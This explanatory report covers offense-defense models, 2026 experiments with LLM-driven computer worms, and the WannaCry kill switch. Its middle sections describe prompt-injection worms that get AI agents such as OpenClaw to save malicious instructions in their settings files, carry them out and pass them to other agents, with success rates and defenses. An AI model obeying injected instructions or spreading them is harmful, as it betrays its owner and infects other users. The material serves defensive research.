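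From this, Garfinkel and Dafoe define the ratio-for-success as the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that would give the attacker a chosen level of success. If a defender spends $1 million and the attacker needs $3 million, the ratio is one third. A higher ratio means an easier attack. Earlier writers often treated the ratio as fixed, so that an attacker would need $6 million against a defender who spends $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe let it vary with the defender's investment, D.

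Their first model is an invasion across a border with N points where the attacker might strike. At most M soldiers can usefully fit at one point, and attackers need to outnumber defenders there by more than B to 1 to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so spreads soldiers evenly, while the attacker puts M soldiers at as many points as possible. The number of attackers who get through at each point attacked is the number sent there minus B times the number of defenders, or zero if that is negative.

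Take ten points, room for 100 soldiers at each, and a B of two. With equal forces, the results are:

| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 80 |
| 200 | 20 | 2 | 120 |
| 300 | 30 | 3 | 120 |
| 400 | 40 | 4 | 80 |
| 500 | 50 | 5 | 0 |

The attacker gains at first because the defender's line is thin everywhere and the attacker can choose where to be strong. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this gap exploitation. Later the attacker has no room to concentrate further at any one point, while the defender keeps filling in the line. They call this defensive saturation.

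The value of B is disputed. An old military rule of thumb puts it at three, but the Dupuy Institute found no support for any version of that rule in data on 628 engagements. The pattern holds as long as the defense has some local advantage.

The second model concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A system has N flaws, one unit of effort finds one flaw, and the two sides search independently. Up to the point where either side has found everything, the attacker can expect

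E[S] = A × (N − D)/N

zero days. With 100 flaws and equal effort, the attacker gets 9 zero days if both sides find 10 flaws, 25 if both find 50, and 9 again if both find 90. If both find all 100, there are none left.

The ratio-for-success follows the same curve. When the defender has found 50 flaws, an attacker needs two units of effort to expect one zero day, so the defender has put in 25 times as much. At 90 flaws, the attacker needs ten units and the ratio falls to nine. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that the balance would shift towards defense if both sides used similar automated tools and so tended to find the same flaws. But the model leaves out new flaws, which real software gains with almost every update.

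In both models, the share of attempts that succeed falls from the start. In the border table, it falls from 80% of the attackers to 60%, then 40%, 20% and zero. But the number of successes rises at first. Early growth therefore favors the attacker only if that number matters, as it does when one zero day is enough to break into a power company.

The general version of the model also has only one round, with no reinforcements. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that adding rounds would seldom change the pattern, but they haven't explored this in depth. The lack of reinforcements matters after launch, because a surprised defender can move troops towards the gap if the attack lasts long enough.

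They doubt that the pattern holds for missile defense. Suppose that A missiles attack a ship, which fires D interceptors and divides them evenly among the incoming missiles. If each interceptor hits its missile with probability P, and each missile that gets past them hits the ship with probability Q, the expected number of hits is

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

With P at 80%, Q at 50% and ten missiles on each side, the ship takes one hit on average. With a hundred on each side, it takes ten. Growth always favors the attacker in this model, because the defense never reaches a point where it covers every possible path. A wall of interceptors could in principle cover them all, but interceptors that dense would get in each other's way or destroy each other. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider swarms of defensive drones more promising, since drones can hover, coordinate and deal with several attackers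 in turn.

Defenders can still reduce hits by using more interceptors than there are missiles. Thirty interceptors against ten missiles cut the expected hits from one to 0.04. Under the formula, however, equal growth on both sides will not eventually protect the ship.

### Layers, and how fast defenders notice

An intruder in a company's network usually has to get through several defenses in turn, which gives the defenders time. Lohn models this with a version of his layered defenses in which each layer only delays the attacker. As before, there are n layers and N attempts. Let τ be the time an attacker needs to get through one layer, and λ the rate at which defenders detect and remove an intruder.

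An attacker gets through one layer undetected with probability e^(−λτ), and through all of them with probability e^(−λτn). The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

L = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτn))ᴺ

The product λτ compares the two sides' speeds. If it is one, defenders take as long to detect an intruder, on average, as the intruder takes to get through a layer. When L is small, the number of layers needed is about

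n = ln(N/L)/(λτ)

To keep the chance of a breach at one in a thousand, defenders need this many layers:

| λτ | 1,000 attempts | 1 million attempts | 1 billion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28 | 42 | 56 |
| 1 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
| 2 | 7 | 11 | 14 |

When λτ is one, defenders need only seven more layers if the number of attempts grows a thousandfold. Halving the relative speed of detection doubles the layers needed, whatever the number of attempts. If AI made both sides a thousand times faster, λτ would stay the same, but attackers could fit a thousand times as many attempts into a month, so defenders would need those seven extra layers. Lohn thinks it is hard to predict which side will speed up more. Many attack steps already run at machine speed, and attackers often go slowly to avoid setting off alerts.

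In this model, the number of defenders affects the detection rate, λ. If doubling the number of analysts doubles λ, it helps as much as doubling the number of layers. With three layers and a λτ of 0.5, a single attacker gets through 22% of the time. Doubling λ cuts that to 5%.

Lohn adds a risk of detection to each failed try by attackers who learn from failure. With 100,000 attackers, 15 layers that take about 20 tries each to break, and a 5% chance of detection per failed try, the chance that at least one attacker gets through every layer is just under 5%. Doubling the number of attackers raises that chance to about 9%, while doubling the number of layers reduces it to about two in a hundred million.

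If fifteen layers all accepted the same administrator's password, an attacker who had it could get through them as easily as through one. On the defenders' side, Lohn leaves out that a repair made after one attacker's attempt may stop the other attackers too.

### Four conditions for outnumbering an attacker

In each of these models, a defender counts only by affecting the attack before the harm is complete. Call the time from launch until then H. To count, a defender must notice the attack or hear of it, reach the place where it can be stopped, and have permission to act, all within H. There must also be room to act alongside the others. If there are T defenders in total, the number who count is

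E = the smaller of m and T × a × b × c

where a is the share who learn of the attack in time, b the share of those who can reach it, c the share of those who are allowed to act, and m the number who can act at once. Defenders outnumber the attackers at the moment of use only if E is greater than A.

Suppose ten attackers face an organization of 10,000 people. A tenth of the organization's people hear about the attack in time, a tenth of those are close enough to help, and half of those have the authority to intervene, which leaves 50. If only five can work on the problem at once, the attackers outnumber them two to one, and hiring another 10,000 people would make no difference. If all 50 could work at once, the defenders would outnumber the attackers five to one.

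**Noticing in time.** If defenders detect an attack at a constant rate λ, their chance of noticing it before it ends is 1 − e^(−λH), where H is how long the attack lasts. More watchers raise λ, and a slower attack raises H. In the border model, the defenders are at a disadvantage because they learn where the attack is only when it arrives. The Allies exploited this before the Normandy landings of 1944 by misleading Germany about where they would land, which kept German forces spread out along the coast.

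Defenders who arrive in small groups lose most of the benefit of their numbers, like the hundred who came one at a time. The first to arrive can do better by waiting for the rest, if the harm in the meantime is bearable. On a computer network, access matters more than distance, because an expert who can't connect to the affected machine can't help defend it.

Lohn's model treats detection and removal as one event, but defenders may need permission to act on what they detect. If nine alerts in ten wait for a manager's approval until it is too late, the effective λ falls to a tenth. If λτ was one before the delays, defenders facing a million attempts would then need more than 200 layers instead of 21. Granting permission in advance avoids this delay, though it also lets defenders act on false alarms.

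**Acting together** is the condition that separates the square law from the linear one. It fails in the doorway and for interceptors that would collide. Not everyone has to fight, however. In a variant of MacKay's model, support staff make each fighter more effective in proportion to their number per fighter, and the force is strongest when half its members are in support.

When an attack needs continuing effort, defenders get repeated chances to meet all four conditions. If too few defenders are in place in the first hour, others can travel, get permission and organize while the attacker has to keep working to continue the attack. Defenders also have time in a self-spreading attack, but they have to meet the conditions in more and more places.

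A one-shot attack fails the first condition. If a hundred guards stood around a bomb, all with authority to disarm it and well drilled in working together, three conditions would hold. But the explosion would be over in a small fraction of a second, and people take about a fifth of a second to react to anything, so even ten thousand guards could not notice it in time.

The result changes if the bomb has a one-hour timer that starts with an audible click. H is then an hour, and a hundred people searching the building have a much better chance of finding the bomb than one person does. A missile lies between these cases. Its flight may last only minutes, which is too short to gather a crowd of defenders but long enough for interceptors that are already in place and have permission to fire.

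## Laboratory experiments with AI-driven worms

Code Red and Slammer each carried a fixed attack, so a single patch or filter could stop every copy. In 2026 several research groups tested worms that use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to decide what to do at each step. Such a worm may keep spreading after defenders fix any one flaw, but running a large model at every step makes it slow.

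### A worm that devises its own attacks

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe building a worm and releasing it in a sealed virtual network of 33 machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices such as cameras. The machines ran various versions of Linux and Windows, and each had at least one flaw common in real companies, such as outdated software, a default password or a careless setting. Each of the 15 runs started from one copy of the worm and lasted seven days without human help.

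The worm looks for machines it can reach, picks one, and uses the model to find the machine's weaknesses and work out how to exploit them. If the attack succeeds, the worm installs a copy of itself, which starts looking for its own targets. A software framework around the model splits the work into small steps, records what has failed, and supplies technical notes when they are relevant. The copies share stolen passwords, and each reserves its target so that two copies don't attack the same machine.

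On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies had seven generations. Guan and colleagues give 23.1 machines as 73.8% of the network, but it is 70% of the network's 33 machines. Their 73.8% matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 flaws.

Only 44% of individual attempts ended in administrator control. Faulty code, rather than a wrong idea, caused two thirds of the failures. Other copies of the worm could try the same machine again later, which made up for many of these failures.

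### Days instead of minutes

The number of infected machines rose at a roughly steady rate at first, then levelled off as only the hard-to-infect machines remained. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, infecting a little over three machines a day. Code Red took about 12 hours to reach most of its victims, and Slammer took ten minutes.

One likely reason growth was not exponential is that the 15 runs shared 30 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run the model. Each run could make about ten requests at once, however many machines it had infected, so new copies competed for the same computing power. In a real attack, captured GPUs would add to that power, and growth might be closer to exponential. But Guan and colleagues point out that a worm that started with a single GPU could also spread more slowly than theirs did.

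The worm spread in a straight line over time, as if from a steady supply of attacking machines, so a team that could clean and repair five machines a day would probably have kept up with it. The team would have to fix the flaw as well as remove the worm, because surviving copies can retake a machine that is still vulnerable.

If growth were exponential and still took five days to reach half the network, the average doubling time would be about 30 hours. Having ten times as many defenders would then gain about four days, enough to bring in outside help. Guan and colleagues expect this time to shrink as models and processors improve.

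### What one fix can still stop

In the test network, fixing a flaw usually protected only the machine that had it, so defenders would have had to find and fix dozens of different flaws. Having more people helps with that work, although they would do better to start before the worm arrives.

New flaws add to defenders' work. Guan and colleagues set up three of the machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm used public notices about these flaws and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An organization that takes weeks to install a patch would be exposed for most of that time.

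There is also no central service to switch off. A company that runs a commercial model could close an attacker's account, but this worm used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and is designed to run it on captured machines. The copies still have things in common, and each of these might be a weakness that defenders could attack in all of them.

The model needs a GPU with about 80 gigabytes of memory. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-center GPUs have shipped in four years, most of them with enough memory, but many ordinary offices probably have none. An infected machine without a suitable GPU has to send its requests to a machine that has one. Defenders could look for that traffic or concentrate on protecting the few machines with suitable GPUs.

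In the main runs, every request travelled back through the chain of copies to the first infected machine, so disconnecting that machine would have left all the other copies without a model. The worm's design lets copies switch to other GPU machines, but the main runs did not test whether the worm could set up the model on them. In a separate test, the researchers gave the worm administrator access to such machines, and it got the model working in 22 of 32 attempts. If the worm reached five of these machines and each attempt were independent, the chance of failing on all five would be 0.3%. Defenders would therefore need to keep the worm away from nearly all such machines.

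**The software framework.** The worm's copies contacted one another in recognizable ways and kept reusing the same passwords, so a rule that detects one copy could detect the rest. But the researchers deliberately did not disguise the worm, and an attacker might use the model to vary these patterns. The worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get around security controls.

All the copies ran the same model and made the same kinds of mistakes, such as often wasting effort on web pages that did not exist. Decoys designed to exploit these mistakes might fool every copy, but Guan and colleagues did not test this.

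Limiting which machines can connect to each other is a more dependable fix, because it works whichever flaw the worm exploits. The test network was the worst case, since every machine could reach every other. Even so, with many copies attacking, the worm spread to a given machine within a week only 62% of the time. If each infected machine could reach just one other vulnerable machine, it would cause at most about 0.62 new infections on average in that week, and the outbreak would probably die out.

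The experiment can't show how far the worm would get in a real company, because every machine had a flaw, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and nobody was monitoring the network.

### Instructions that spread between AI agents

In other experiments, the victims are AI agents, which are programs that use an LLM to read messages, keep files and act on their owner's behalf. The worm is a piece of text containing instructions. An agent that accepts the instructions saves them and passes them on to other agents.

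*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active installations. Each agent reads a settings file when it starts and treats the contents as authoritative. The attack reached the agent through a web link, an add-on from a public marketplace, or a direct message, and tried to get it to add malicious instructions to that file. The researchers tested every combination of these three routes, three harmful tasks and five models 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials.

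A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the instructions, carried out the harmful task after a restart, and passed the instructions on. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, ranging from 40% with the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. Attacks through add-ons succeeded 82% of the time, and those through the other two routes a little over half the time. Retrying also helped here, raising the success rate with DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% on the first attempt to 78% within three attempts.

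The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five steps. Chains that used add-ons averaged 4.8 steps, while chains that used direct messages averaged 3.0 because each agent reworded the text, which made the instructions vaguer.

Zhang and colleagues then projected the spread through 40,000 agents, assuming that each infected agent contacts five others per round. If owners clean 5% of infected agents each round, at least 95% of agents end up infected, whichever of the five models they use. If owners clean half, 37% to 58% do. By the same formulas, stopping the outbreak would require cleaning two thirds of infected agents every round with the most resistant model and 81% with the least resistant. These figures depend heavily on the contact rate, which the researchers did not measure. With one contact per round, cleaning half is enough to end the outbreak.

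Some of OpenClaw's existing security settings did far better than cleaning up afterwards. With four of the models, the three stages succeeded at these rates:

| Setting | Saves the instructions | Carries out the task | Passes them on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting the commands an agent may run prevented the harm, but the agent still spread the worm. A sandbox confines the agent's changes to a temporary space and then discards them, so the worm's instructions never reach the real settings file. Written warnings to the agent were much less effective. The strictest reduced the attack's overall success rate from 65% to 37%.

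Zhang and colleagues found 50 configurations from real use online, and none had the sandbox switched on. OpenClaw's developers could protect many agents at once by turning it on by default, which would do more than thousands of owners cleaning up one agent at a time.

Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread outside the laboratory, because real chats are busier than the test channels and a person might notice an odd request. Success also depended on the program being attacked. Attacks through add-ons succeeded 91% of the time on OpenClaw. With the same model, an adapted attack succeeded 57% of the time on Hermes Agent, which scans add-ons for dangerous code.

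In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) examined whether such text could cross from one agent program to another. They studied three programs, which they left unnamed while the developers worked on fixes, and found 31 places where saved text could later return to the model. In each program, one message infected a chain of three agents without further human action. The infection also spread between programs without further human action. Two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, complied every time. Zha and Wang did not publish the number of trials, so the 100% figures are hard to compare with the AgentWorm results.

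In the program used to test permissions, switching off messaging stopped the spread but left the infection in place. Switching off file writing did the reverse. Removing both permissions stopped the worm but kept agents from doing their normal work.

Their own defense tracks text from outside and anything the agent writes under its influence. It stops the agent from rereading such text while the agent can still send messages or take other risky actions. The defense blocked every attack they had demonstrated, but they tried it on only one of the three programs. They also proved that, if the tracking misses nothing, no worm of this kind can persist under the defense.

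### Simulated company networks, with and without defenders

No one tried to stop these worms during the attacks. Nor does anyone try to stop the AI agents in the best-known hacking tests, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs on simulated company networks. The agents in these tests break in and move from machine to machine, but they do not have to copy themselves.

Models' results on these networks improved quickly in 2026. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had taken over a small company network called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and an industrial network in 3 of 10. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the attack on the company network involves 32 steps and that models did steadily better with larger computing budgets.

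AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from December, describes tests on a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, with a fastest time of 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated computing cost of $50. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, a setup error gave it a head start, and no security team was watching. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still responded to the result by urging organizations to revisit their risk assessments.

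OpenAI can cut off users of its own models, so a worm would more likely rely on open-weight ones. The Decoder reports in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* that AISI found these were four to seven months behind frontier models in hacking ability, down from six to ten months. The best open-weight models may not fit on a single GPU, but worms could probably soon do more than Guan and colleagues' worm, which used a model from 2025.

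Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, did add active defenders. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attack the same simulated networks with and without AI agents defending them. On two of the networks, the attacker had an hour to capture as many digital flags as it could. With Opus 4.6 also defending, it captured:

| Defenders | 6-machine network | 30-machine network |
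|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 flags | 20 of 30 flags |
| One agent, on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent with access to every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Thirty defenders cost $63 in model fees and did no better than a single defender that cost $1.31 and could reach the whole network. A single defender confined to one machine made little difference because the attacker went around it. Access mattered more here than the number of defenders, at least while one agent could work fast enough to cover 30 machines.

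The defenders succeeded, but on the larger network they blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable, which would be an outage for a real company. Scoring can account for such disruption. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), the automated defender with the best overall score earned it largely by being more cautious about intervening.

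The defenders also won mostly by securing the machines early. They finished their first round of repairs within 15 minutes, while the attacker needed at least 22 minutes to capture its first flag even when no one was defending.

On two more realistic networks, the defenders got a 30-minute head start. In a military scenario, the attacker went from capturing all 16 machines to capturing none. On a company network, the defender slowed the attacker by a factor of three and cut the number of captured machines by 45%. A smaller defending model noticed the intruder on the company network ten times sooner, but it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

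Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give one result for each arrangement, so some of the differences between arrangements may be due to chance. Their attacker also did not copy itself. No published experiment seems to have tested a self-copying AI worm against active defenders.

### Hutchins on speed and preparation

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped WannaCry, thinks people worry too much about AI attacks at "machine speed". In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026), he points out that worms have spread without human help since 1988, when the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under a day. Language models are among the slowest forms of automation. He estimates that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

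The experiments support him on speed. Guan and colleagues' worm needed five days to infect about 16 machines, all of them vulnerable. The model adds the ability to attack many different kinds of machine, including some with flaws that nobody knew about when the model was trained.

Hutchins also argued that AI attacks were too unreliable and expensive to be attractive. He cited an AISI test in which Mythos Preview took over an undefended network in only 3 of 10 attempts, which he calculated cost $2,500 to $12,500 each. Later results have greatly weakened that argument. The success rate had already doubled in AISI's May tests, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run in December cost about $50 on a harder network. Even allowing for the head start, cost no longer looks like much of an obstacle. Hutchins also observed that few criminals were using AI for whole intrusions, which laboratory results can't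 settle.

Hutchins's advice to defenders is sounder. According to figures he quotes from the security company CrowdStrike, criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first machine or account they captured, and the fastest took 27 seconds. If an organization needs 30 minutes to lock accounts and disconnect machines, an intruder moving at the average speed will already have spread, even if an AI raises the alarm instantly. Hutchins would rather organizations put passwords where intruders can't get at them, give each machine a different administrator password, and stop most machines from connecting to each other. When there are clear signs of theft, he wants software to isolate the machine without waiting for a person to decide.

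The results from the defended networks in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* support the same conclusion. The defenders did best when they secured machines before the intruder reached them, and the one that detected the attack fastest still lost. This is a reason not to rely on AI to react to attacks, but AI can also help defenders prepare for them. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several models to search a test version of its own research platform for weaknesses. Its staff fixed several of these weaknesses, including one that would have let intruders impersonate other users.

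Preparation is never complete, so some attacks will get through. When they do, a slow worm gives defenders a chance to respond that Slammer did not. They can use it only if their organization lets them act quickly enough. Hutchins has seen the steps from first alert to finished repair take days, and even this worm could have taken over half the network in that time.

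## Computer worm outbreaks and the WannaCry kill switch

WannaCry, the ransomware worm that Hutchins stopped in 2017, is the best-known case of defenders finding a shared weakness after an attack had begun. It spread through a flaw in Windows file sharing. The attack method, EternalBlue, reportedly came from the US National Security Agency, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had stolen and published it. Microsoft had released a patch in March, two months before the outbreak, but many owners hadn't installed it.

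### Friday 12 May 2017

Lee, Mercer and colleagues at Talos, Cisco's security research group, traced the first requests for the worm's web domain to 8:24 am British time. They saw a rise in scanning of their decoy machines shortly before 10 am. The worm may have started earlier, since Bizcommunity's *Evolution of the ransomware* reports that the security company Kaspersky Lab found signs of it in network logs from Thursday. The worm infected 7,000 computers in its first hour, according to testimony summarized in JD Supra's *U.S. House Holds Hearing on WannaCry*.

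The first hospital trusts reported problems in the late morning, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an official inquiry into how the attack affected England's National Health Service (NHS). The national emergency team heard about the attack at 1:06 pm.

Hutchins was supposed to have the week off from Kryptos Logic, the security company where he tracked botnets. He described the day in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), which he posted the next day. At about 10 am he checked a British platform where security staff share threat information and saw nothing significant. When he came home from lunch at about 2:30 pm, it was full of posts about NHS systems failing across the country. Ransomware in one public body was not unusual, but he doubted that so many NHS employees had opened a malicious email at once, so he suspected that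 it was spreading some other way.

Hutchins got a copy of the program from a fellow researcher known as Kafeine and ran it on a test machine. It immediately tried to contact an unregistered domain, so he registered the domain and pointed it at his company's sinkhole. Neino (2017), the company's chief executive, puts this at about 3 pm in *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino*.

A new domain takes a while to become reachable everywhere. In the meantime, Hutchins ran the program again, and this time it encrypted the dummy files on his test machine and began trying to connect to random addresses through the Windows file-sharing service. He asked on Twitter whether anyone could confirm this. Seconds after the domain went live, a Talos analyst asked for Hutchins's copy of the program but couldn't get it to do anything, because the domain had disabled it. Neither of them knew this, and Hutchins had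 no time to investigate because his sinkhole servers were close to maximum load.

NHS England declared a major incident at 4 pm. At 6:23 pm, Hutchins asked an employee to check whether the worm would switch to other domains later. About five minutes later, the employee said that registering the domain had set off the encryption, which would have meant that Hutchins himself had encrypted everyone's files.

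Hutchins contacted Kafeine, who sent him a new tweet by Darien Huss, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint. Huss had found the opposite, that the program no longer ran now that the domain was registered. Hutchins confirmed this by running the program while it could reach the domain, and nothing happened. He then changed a setting on the test machine to block the connection, and the program encrypted the files.

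So the switch had been working for about three and a half hours before anyone was sure of it. The National Audit Office dates it to the evening, which is closer to when researchers understood it than to when it took effect.

During those hours, hospitals could not know that the danger had eased. Besides the trusts that the worm had locked out of their devices, 46 others reported disruption. Some of them had shut down email and other systems because they had received no central advice, and a few may have done so after the domain was live. Disconnecting from the internet could make things worse if the worm was already inside a network, because the kill switch didn't protect machines that couldn't reach the domain.

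### The check in the code

WannaCry begins by trying to open a web page at a fixed address, whose name is a string of 41 apparently random characters. If the connection succeeds, the program exits. Otherwise, it installs itself, looks for other vulnerable machines and encrypts files. The function that does this takes up 17 lines in Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry: End of Year Retrospective* (2017). Lee and colleagues noticed that most of the characters come from the top two rows of letters on a keyboard, so somebody probably typed them at random.

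Every copy contained the same address, so one registration affected all of them. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, described a second check that also made the program exit if it found a certain entry in the Windows registry, the system's settings database. This check was far less useful to defenders because they would have had to create the entry on each machine.

Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows why the domain check was there. One theory is that the attackers wanted a way to stop the worm themselves. If so, the design was poor, because anyone who watched the program run could also stop the worm by buying the domain name.

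Hutchins prefers the theory that the check was meant to hinder analysis. Researchers often run suspicious programs in a closed test environment that answers requests for any domain, even an unregistered one. A reply from an unregistered domain is therefore a sign of a test environment, and researchers learn little from a program that exits when it gets one. Necurs, another malicious program, requests five random domains and exits only if all five return the same IP address. WannaCry checked a single fixed domain, so once Hutchins had registered it, every copy that could reach it exited, as it would have in a test environment.

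In *WannaCry Aftershock*, a report for the security company Sophos, Mackenzie also considers this the more likely explanation. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) rejects a third explanation, a rumor that Hutchins planted the check himself.

If Hutchins and Mackenzie are right, the weakness was a programming mistake that later attackers could easily avoid, for instance by generating new domain names each time, as Necurs does.

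### What was luck and what was routine

Accounts from the same company disagree about how much Hutchins knew when he registered the domain. Neino told Congress that the team registered it after studying the code and spotting what looked like a way of avoiding detection. Hutchins wrote that he registered it because he had seen the program contact it, and that he didn't yet know what it was for. Hutchins's version is probably more accurate, since he wrote it the next day and it flatters him less.

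But he also says that registering it was part of his job. He looked for unowned domains that malicious software tried to contact, registered them, and pointed them at a sinkhole. The incoming traffic showed where the infected machines were, so their owners could be told. His team then looked through the code for a way to disable the software. He had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year.

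It was luck that registering this particular domain stopped the worm, but it was much less surprising that somebody registered it on the first day.

Another researcher would probably have found the kill switch before Saturday if Hutchins had not. The check came at the very start of the program, and several teams had copies. Huss was analyzing the program separately, and so was Fox-IT, whose *Massive outbreak of ransomware variant infects large amounts of computers* (2017) described the switch the same day and called it a sloppy mistake. But both wrote about the switch after Hutchins had already activated it, so their accounts are weaker evidence than they seem that others would have found it without him.

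A few hours' delay could have led to many more encrypted machines, though. If the worm grew from 7,000 machines after its first hour to a few hundred thousand by about 3 pm, when Hutchins registered the domain, the number doubled roughly once an hour. At that rate, registering the domain three hours later would have meant about eight times as many encrypted machines, as long as enough vulnerable machines remained. As in the search model, having several teams at work helps partly because the first success comes sooner.

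According to WiredGov's *Faster action needed on lessons of WannaCry attack* (2018), the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee said the NHS was lucky that the attack came on a Friday afternoon in summer and that somebody found the kill switch fairly quickly. "We got lucky with Wannacry," a former head of US federal computer security told the House Science Committee.

Registering the domain was only part of the work. Hutchins might not have looked for a sample without the posts on the sharing platform run by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and he got the sample from Kafeine.

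**Keeping the domain online.** The domain protected machines only while a server answered their requests. Hutchins recalls in TechCentral that 5,000 or 6,000 systems connected as soon as he registered it. His servers were already busy with a large botnet that his employer had redirected to them the week before. Attackers then flooded the servers with traffic, first from the Mirai botnet and later from other sources. According to Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry: Two Weeks and 16 Million Averted Ransoms Later* (2017), the worm could have resumed spreading if the servers had failed in the first 48 hours.

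These floods required continuing effort from the attackers, and the company responded by adding capacity. A colleague known as 2sec4u kept the servers running, the hosting company OVH absorbed at least one flood, and Amazon and Cloudflare later provided free support. A single discovery had stopped the self-spreading attack, but keeping the kill switch working took a group of people and a lot of equipment.

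The NCSC helped keep other defenders from mistaking the sinkhole for a criminal server. Kryptos Logic notes that some internet providers and firewall operators may have blocked the domain for a time, which would have removed the protection from machines behind them. The FBI and Shadowserver, a nonprofit that collects data on infected computers, passed warnings to victims outside Britain. Hutchins stayed up all night working with both organizations.

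However, this fix was easier to apply than most. Hutchins didn't need anyone's permission, because anyone can buy a domain name, and he could act on every infected network that could reach the domain, even though he had access to none of them.

### How many machines WannaCry encrypted and reached

Published totals for WannaCry infections range from about 200,000 to 16 million, largely because some are estimates of the machines it encrypted, while others include machines on which it started, reached the kill-switch domain and exited without doing damage.

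Kryptos Logic made most of the estimates from requests to its sinkhole. A machine normally contacted the domain once when the worm first ran, and again at each restart if the worm had installed itself before the kill switch was active. The company assumed one to three restarts a day. It also tried to account for offices where many machines share one internet address, homes where the address keeps changing, and curious people visiting the domain in a web browser.

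Hutchins's live map of infections distorted the first public figures by counting thousands of curious people who had clicked on links to the domain. *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy* (MalwareTech, 2017) gave a corrected count of 416,989 connections by 19 May. This figure probably counts separate addresses, as Kryptos Logic's figures do, because it lies between the roughly 100,000 addresses that Kryptos Logic saw in the first two days and the 727,000 it saw in two weeks.

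| Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| A few hundred thousand | Machines encrypted before the switch (Kryptos Logic, May 2017) |
| 1 to 2 million | Machines affected before the switch (Neino, June 2017) |
| 2 to 3 million | Machines reached after the switch but not encrypted (Kryptos Logic, May 2017) |
| 14 to 16 million | Infections and reinfections made harmless in about two weeks (Kryptos Logic, May 2017) |
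| 60 million | Attempts blocked in the first month (Neino, June 2017) |
| About 900 million | Attempts blocked by December 2017 (Kryptos Logic) |

The figures in the first two rows conflict. Neino based his on how fast the attack was moving, but the lower figure fits other evidence better. In Newswise's *Cybercrime expert says computer infection rate of WannaCry attack may not be as widespread as initially reported*, a cybercrime researcher named Warner points out that the damage and ransom payments that usually follow such an outbreak were largely missing. He adds that the sinkhole counted attempts, not infections.

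Kryptos Logic presumes that the familiar WannaCry figure of 200,000 machines came from a summary of its own sinkhole data, which would mean that most of those machines escaped encryption. MalwareTech wrote in 2026 that WannaCry had reached 3 to 16 million computers. The upper figure seems to come from the count of infections and reinfections, which can include the same computer many times.

Estimates of infected machines based on sinkhole requests are uncertain. One large organization had no infections in the first three days. A single machine was infected on 18 May, and a week later the sinkhole had received nearly 150,000 requests from the organization. Kryptos Logic estimated that these came from at least 15,000 machines, and possibly 150,000.

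The NHS figures count organizations and are more reliable, although they rely partly on the organizations' own reports. WannaCry locked 34 of England's 236 trusts out of devices, along with 595 family doctors' practices and eight other bodies. Systems at another 21 trusts and 71 other organizations contacted the domain but were not locked out. Some of these had probably been infected after the switch was on, but others may have been checking the domain as part of their security work.

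Twenty-nine of the 34 locked-out trusts were in the north of England, the Midlands and the east. NHS England found no sign that security was worse in those regions. It believes more trusts were locked out there because the worm arrived earlier in the day.

### What the switch left undone

The kill switch didn't recover files that WannaCry had already encrypted. Victims could restore them only from a backup, as the Associated Press noted in *An alert researcher, cooperation helped stem cyberattack* (2017). The ransom was $300 at first, but Mackenzie warns that the attackers didn't monitor payments or supply a way to decrypt the files.

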